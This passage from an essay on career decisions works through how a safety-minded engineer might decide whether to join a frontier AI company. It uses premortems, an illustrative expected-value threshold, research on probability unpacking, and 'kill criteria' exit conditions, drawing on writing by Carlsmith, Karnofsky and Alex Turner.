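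People who have worked at Anthropic have drawn different conclusions from similar beliefs. Fortune (2026) quoted Hubinger, who still works there, as saying that the company doesn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and isn't clearly on track to get one. Benton, who left its safety team, thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. Carlsmith imagined the industry without Anthropic, which let him judge whether the company improves on its rivals, but not whether it is careful enough to prevent a disaster.

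### How well the post works as a self-check

Carlsmith gave outsiders more to hold him to than most people who join a frontier company do, and the engineer could copy several things he did. He stated objections in a form many critics would accept, conceded some of them, and negotiated terms before he started. He also named one circumstance that would count strongly in favour of leaving, and wrote that if he came to think the job was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave.

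But Carlsmith wrote that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and that he wouldn't explain the details. He also thought finding better work was the most likely reason he would eventually leave. He may have considered this carefully in private, but readers couldn't challenge reasoning he hadn't published.

The timing also limited what the public arguments could change. Carlsmith had finished at Open Philanthropy the previous Friday and was due to start at Anthropic in the middle of the month. He called the comment about his shares a good nudge to think harder, and he could still decide what to do with them. An equally good comment about whether to take the job would have reached him after he had left Open Philanthropy. The people he consulted beforehand may already have made the case against joining.

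The post answers objections, and someone answering an objection can stop once she has a reasonable reply. In a premortem, she has to assume that the reply failed and explain how. Suppose the engineer copies Carlsmith's condition and decides to leave if she can't publish what she wants. In her failure story, it is December 2028 and she has written nothing critical of the company for two years, though nobody refused her permission. She was busy, the communications staff asked friendly questions about her first draft, and after a while she no longer had much she wanted to say. Because the condition depends on what she wants to publish, it was never met. Carlsmith mentions most of these pressures himself, but listing them is easier than noticing how they could make the safeguard fail.

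Carlsmith's post can't show that he chose correctly, however well he argued, because a trained philosopher could probably have written an equally thoughtful post about turning the job down. The engineer can test this on herself by drafting two announcements, one accepting the offer and one declining it, each with her answers to the best objections. If both persuade her, she has learned that she can argue well for either choice. She should then send both drafts to her critics while she can still change her mind.

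## Turning failure stories into a decision and exit conditions

If the engineer can write a persuasive announcement for either choice, she can't decide by how persuasive each one is. She can instead work out in advance how likely a bad outcome would have to be for her to refuse the job, then check whether her failure stories raise her estimate above that threshold. The numbers in the following example are invented.

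### A worked example

She scores each outcome by its effect on the world, with zero meaning that she made no difference. Joining scores +10 if it goes well and −15 if it goes badly. The nonprofit, her best alternative, scores +2. If p is the chance that joining goes badly, its expected score is

10(1 − p) − 15p = 10 − 25p.

This is more than 2 only when p, the chance of a bad outcome, is below 32 percent, so she should join only in that case. She has already cut her confidence from 90 percent to 70 because of Friedman's results, which leaves a 30 percent chance that joining goes badly and gives joining an expected score of 2.5. Without a premortem, she would narrowly accept.

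Next she estimates a 25 percent chance of failure story A (her work mainly speeds up capabilities), 20 percent of story B (the company ignores her tests or uses them for reassurance) and 15 percent of story C (her views drift and she stays too long). If the three are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.51, so the chance of at least one is 49 percent, and joining now scores −2.25.

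She looks for safeguards. The company agrees to write down which test results will delay a launch, so she lowers story B to 10 percent. She arranges to live on her old salary and to keep seeing her friends at the nonprofit, and lowers story C to 5 percent. She finds nothing that would make story A less likely. The chance of at least one failure falls to 36 percent (1 − 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.95), which is still too high.

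So far she has taken the nonprofit's +2 for granted. When she runs a premortem on that job too, she thinks to ask which models the nonprofit can test, and learns that it can test only those already on sale. She lowers its score to 0. Joining now has to beat 0 instead of 2, so the threshold rises to 10/25, or 40 percent, and she joins.

| What she has done | Chance that joining goes badly | Threshold | Choice |
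|---|---|---|---|
| Made an overall guess | 30 percent | 32 percent | Join |
| Estimated three failure stories | 49 percent | 32 percent | Decline |
| Added safeguards | 36 percent | 32 percent | Decline |
| Run a premortem on the nonprofit | 36 percent | 40 percent | Join |

The last answer depends on two facts she can check before her two weeks are up. If the company refuses to put its rule in writing, story B goes back to 20 percent, the total rises to 43 percent, and she should decline. If the nonprofit is about to get access to unreleased models, its score may return to +2, and she should also decline. She will learn more by checking these facts than by wondering whether story A deserves 25 percent or 22.

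### Setting the threshold before writing the stories

After adding her safeguards, the engineer had a 36 percent chance of failure, above her threshold of 32 percent. If she badly wanted the job, she could have changed her score for a bad outcome from −15 to −12, which would have raised the threshold to 8/22, just over 36 percent, and let her accept. Someone who wanted to refuse could have chosen −20, which gives a threshold of 27 percent, and skipped the stories. Nobody can show that −15 is more accurate than −12 or −20. She should therefore write down her scores before the stories, while she doesn't know which numbers would give her the answer she wants, and send a copy to the person who judged her critics' objections.

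She did change the nonprofit's score later, but because of a fact anyone could check. She should have planned to examine the nonprofit regardless of what the stories about joining showed. She looked for safeguards that would make joining the company safer, so she should also look for ways to make the nonprofit's work more useful, such as helping it negotiate for access. If that raises its score from 0 to +1, the threshold is 36 percent and the two jobs are about equal.

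She needs to assess the safeguards with similar care, because people's confidence in the epidemic plan recovered once they had written solutions, whether or not those solutions would have worked. She could let the judge estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk, and count no reduction for any safeguard the company has only promised to consider.

### Overlapping stories

The 49 percent figure is correct only if the three stories are independent. They probably aren't, because an engineer whose views have drifted is less likely to object when the training teams take over her systems. The chance of at least one story happening would be 25 percent if B and C happened only when A did, and 60 percent, the sum of all three, if no two could happen together.

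She can avoid the assumption by estimating the stories in order. She first gives the chance of A, then the chance of B if A doesn't happen, then the chance of C if neither A nor B happens. If her answers are 25, 12 and 8 percent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.75 × 0.88 × 0.92, or 39 percent. This calculation is exact however much the stories overlap, although her three answers are still guesses. The result leaves out failures she hasn't thought of, so she should add something for those.

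### Why a detailed risk seems larger

Her estimate rose from 30 to 49 percent when she replaced one vague possibility with three specific ones, and part of that rise may be an illusion. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in *Support Theory* (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give the same event different probabilities when it is described differently. An event usually seems more likely when someone "unpacks" it by listing the ways it could happen. The list may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or make them pay more attention to ones they already knew.

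In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. They gave the doctors a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had the same list with three more diagnoses added, including appendicitis. "None of the above" on the short list should have received the same probability as the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" combined on the long list. Doctors with the short list gave it 50 percent on average, while those with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69 percent.

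In another of their experiments, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The four covered every possibility, but the average estimates added up to 164 percent, and each was higher than the frequency in the medical literature. The effect also influenced decisions. When a description of a patient with a headache mentioned several possible diagnoses, 32 percent of medical students recommended a brain scan, compared with 20 percent when it mentioned only sinusitis.

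Splitting doesn't always raise an estimate. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which splitting often made an event seem less likely, especially when people already had the details in mind. Redden and Frederick think extra detail makes an event harder to take in, and that people treat this difficulty as a sign the event is improbable. Edward Wisniewski and his co-authors found that naming an atypical example also lowered estimates. So if the engineer spells out a far-fetched failure, she may end up less worried than if she had left it vague.

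Neither 30 nor 49 percent is obviously the better figure. The engineer may have overlooked some causes when she made the first estimate, and overestimated the ones she described when she made the second. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, so the engineer should split success into specific stories too. Suppose that after the safeguards, her success stories add up to 84 percent and her failure stories to 36. The total is 120 percent, which is impossible. Scaling both down to total 100 puts failure at 30 percent, which is below even her original threshold of 32.

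The correction is crude because it assumes that detail inflated both figures by the same proportion. But if such a small adjustment changes the answer, she has learned from the calculation only that the options are close. She could then give more weight to the objections she had to concede to her critics, or choose the job that would be easier to leave.

### People who reject the sum

Some people think it is wrong to help build dangerous AI even when the expected result is good. They wouldn't accept a 36 percent chance of seriously harming strangers even if a 64 percent chance of helping them outweighed it, particularly when the strangers haven't agreed to the gamble.

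William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a less absolute rule in *Principles for the AGI race*, which is to avoid imposing "significant risks to others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". In the engineer's final calculation, joining scored about +1 and the nonprofit 0, based on numbers she made up. This is far from overwhelming evidence, so by Saunders's principle she should decline even though joining scored higher.

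She could build a milder version into the threshold by joining only if that beats the alternative by a fixed margin. With a margin of 5 points and the nonprofit scored at 0, she would join only if the chance of a bad outcome were below 20 percent. But someone who thinks the work is forbidden shouldn't express this as a very large negative score, since a large enough benefit could still outweigh it. He should first decide whether the job is forbidden. The failure stories can help, because he may find that a job that looked like safety work would involve training more capable models.

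A rule against causing harm doesn't make every refusal right, either. The engineer could turn the company down on principle and then take a job that does no good. She still has to choose among the options the rule allows.

### Conditions for leaving

Whatever she chooses, she will know more in a year than she does now. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who teaches decision-making, recommends attaching "kill criteria" to a goal, which are conditions set in advance under which a person will give it up. Wharton's *It’s Not You—It’s Your Goals* (2023), which draws on her book *Quit*, explains that merely having a goal can make people persist after it has stopped being worthwhile. Expert Texas Hold'em players fold about 80 percent of their hands, while amateurs play more than half. Good players also decide beforehand to quit if, for example, they have lost a certain amount, stronger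 opponents have joined, or they are tired.

According to the podcast Coaching for Leaders, Duke thinks the best criteria contain "both a state and a date". Without a date, the engineer could see the training teams' share of her systems rise every month and always decide to wait another month. She can turn each failure story into an exit condition by naming someone who will ask her about it. If she declines the job, she also needs a condition for reconsidering.

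| Story | Observable event | Date | Who asks | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: her work speeds up capabilities | The training teams run more than half of the jobs on her systems | 1 December 2027 | The friend who opposed joining | Asks for control over access, and leaves if she doesn't have it by March |
| B: her tests serve as reassurance | The company launches a model despite a result that should have delayed it under the written rule | Within a month of each launch | The judge of her critics' objections | Leaves |
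| C: her views drift | She couldn't live for six months without the salary, or has missed three dinners in a row with her friends from the nonprofit | Every June and December | One of those friends | Repeats the whole decision |
| She declined, and her work makes no difference | The nonprofit still can't test unreleased models | 1 December 2027 | The researcher who argued for joining | Looks again at jobs inside companies |

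None of these events depends on how she feels at the time, unlike Carlsmith's condition about his public writing. The table includes both conditions for leaving and conditions for reconsidering. A commenter on Elmore's *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suggested that employees publicly announce both kinds, as red lines and yellow lines. The commenter also suggested that employees live well below their salary and save most of the rest, so that they don't come to depend on the company's pay.

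Some changes won't match any condition, so she also needs a regular review. 80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* recommends one every 6 to 24 months, or whenever important information is due. An academic, for instance, might commit to reconsidering her career if she hasn't published a certain number of papers by a certain date. At the review, the main question is what the engineer has learned since she made the plan and whether it calls for a change. If she has time, she can also imagine choosing from scratch. AI is changing fast, so six months is probably a better interval for her than 24.

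### Choosing someone to ask

Coaching for Leaders summarises Duke's advice as finding someone "who loves you but doesn't care about your feelings". In *When would you leave Anthropic*, the blogger lovkush describes trying to play this role for a capabilities researcher he met at a party. He first suggested that researchers at frontier companies publish their personal red lines. The researcher replied that this would become a checkbox exercise, with people copying and pasting a standard statement that had no consequences.

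Lovkush and the researcher eventually thought of holding a private conversation every six months, in which an outsider would help the researcher explore their own views. The researcher worried that it would feel like an inquisition, then began to ask what lovkush would think of discussing the big things in his own life every six months. The researcher stopped halfway through the question, apparently because both of them could see that it would be useful. They parted without exchanging contact details. Lovkush admits his memory of the evening is shaky, but his story illustrates why the engineer should put the first conversation in both people's calendars before she starts work.

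A friend outside the company can't see its usage figures, and she may not be free to share them. Before joining, she should ask the company whether she may tell the friend that one of her personal conditions has been met, without saying why. If that isn't allowed, she can use events the friend can see, such as the missed dinners or a public launch, and ask a colleague inside the company to check the rest.

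### Do people keep their conditions?

Exit conditions make joining safer only if she acts on them. Suppose that leaving after a year would raise the score of a bad outcome from −15 to −8. If she were certain to leave, the threshold with the nonprofit at +2 would rise from 32 percent to 44 percent. If she had only an even chance of leaving, a bad outcome would score −11.5 on average and the threshold would be 37 percent. Her 36 percent risk would then be low enough for her to join, even without lowering the nonprofit's score. But that result depends on her predicting whether she would have the courage to leave, and she has strong reason to overestimate her courage.

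Alex Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes how an employer tested its employees' pledges. In 2018 Google DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and other senior staff pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to stop Google from agreeing. He wrote 25 pages of alternative contract terms and oversight rules and sent them to Hassabis, who passed them to two senior policy staff, but neither gave Turner an assessment.

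Google signed the Pentagon contract in April, and Turner says its language on weapons isn't binding. He resigned, but the senior signatories he names were still at Google when he published his essay. Dean left in August, though Turner notes that no public information shows the contract was the reason.

Google's principles had a similar history. In 2018 they listed weapons among the applications the company would not pursue, and Google dropped a bid for a $10 billion contract as a result. It removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, before the Pentagon made its demand.

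Turner was a participant with a grievance, and this was one dispute at one company. The signatories could reply that selling a general model without restrictions isn't the same as supporting weapons. Turner rejects that defence, but the pledge was loose enough to allow it. The pledge didn't specify an event that would require anyone to resign, a date, or a person who would ask about it. He thinks a signatory in this position has three honest options: explain publicly how staying fits the pledge, admit to no longer holding it and say why, or quit. The engineer could promise her friend that she will do one of the three, in writing, within a month of any of her exit conditions being met.

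Investors can use a stop-loss order, which automatically sells a holding when its price falls to a set level. Duke recommends it, but Stansberry Research's *You Need Grit to Quit* warns that people cancel their stop-losses. The engineer's exit conditions aren't automatic, so she will find them even easier to cancel. She could at least agree not to change a condition without telling the person who asks her about it, and not to change it at all in the month it is due.

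### Karnofsky's case against fixed thresholds

Holden Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's plans for dangerous AI, doubts that anyone can write good exit conditions for a company. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said he couldn't "draw a line in the sand". He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would first ask whether a pause would make other companies and governments take the danger more seriously, or whether they would laugh and carry on.

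Karnofsky had practical experience of the problem. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied levels of AI capability to required safeguards. In May 2025, the company adopted stronger protections because it could no longer show that one risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concluded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that expecting a single line between safe and dangerous had been a mistake.

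In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released a new version of the policy, which removed the implied commitment to pause unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, one of the company's justifications was that the old thresholds gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed them, because doing so would trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause. Karnofsky still thought a pause by one company might be right in some circumstances, but he had "very low confidence" that he could define those circumstances well enough to commit to pausing.

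Several readers objected. One wrote that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another said that people had relied on the old promise when making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but he had seen few specifics. The engineer can protect herself by reviewing her decision whenever the company removes a rule she relied on, however good its explanation is.

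Much of Karnofsky's argument doesn't apply to one employee. If a company pauses by mistake, it may lose its place at the frontier for good, and whether the pause helps depends on rivals and governments. An engineer who resigns by mistake loses a job and some shares, and can probably find other useful work. She can also base her exit conditions on who uses her systems and whether the company kept a written promise, which are much easier to establish than how dangerous a model is. Even Karnofsky named one combination of facts that would make him stop.

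His point about incentives does apply to her. If she has promised to leave once the training teams run half of the jobs, she has a reason to avoid looking at the usage figures, or to count a doubtful job as safety work. This is why story A's condition requires her first to ask for control over access, which she loses little by doing, and only later to resign. A colleague could also check the figures for her.

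She should also expect some of her conditions to turn out badly designed. For example, the training teams might pass the halfway mark because they had started running extra safety checks. That would be a good reason to stay, but she should have to convince the friend who opposed her joining that it is.

### If only careful people stay away

A person who doesn't worry about AI won't spend two weeks on a premortem about working at a frontier company. If premortems mostly discourage people who do worry, the companies may fill the same jobs with less careful staff. A commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, who put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50 percent, applied this argument even to capabilities researchers. The commenter thought their replacements would be almost as good at the work but care far less about the danger. Worried employees, in the commenter's view, should stay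 until they could persuade their bosses to pause. Someone replied that the time to pause was now.

Karnofsky expects that if everyone who shared his concerns avoided AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off. He told 80,000 Hours that many of Anthropic's best people are there because they want it to spend effort on safety, and that their talent lets the company do so without falling behind. As an Anthropic employee he has an interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism he describes is plausible. He had a related worry in 2023, writing in *We're Not Ready* that badly designed regulation might leave AI development to the people least concerned about its risks.

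The engineer can include the objection in her calculation. The less careful replacement already appears in her story about declining, and if he would do real damage, the nonprofit's score should fall and the threshold for joining should rise. Also crediting joining for keeping him out would count him twice. In the worked example, examining the alternative led her to accept. A premortem that covers only joining would unfairly discourage careful people, and the remedy is to run one on declining too.

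Careful employees also have to remain willing to act. Turner had hoped that Dean would threaten to leave, because he thought Google would listen to someone it couldn't easily replace. There is some evidence that employees had influence. *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes a New York Times report that Pentagon officials were wary of Google partly because its staff had protested in 2018 and had recently backed Anthropic in court. Google signed anyway. Turner argues that people who stay after an employer crosses their clearest line teach everyone who deals with them to trust their next commitment less.

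If he is right, the companies could employ plenty of careful staff and still lose the benefit of their care. An engineer who joins with exit conditions she will keep to is more useful to the people making the over-caution objection than one who joins because somebody worse might take the job. The second engineer could use that same reason to stay every year, whatever the company did.
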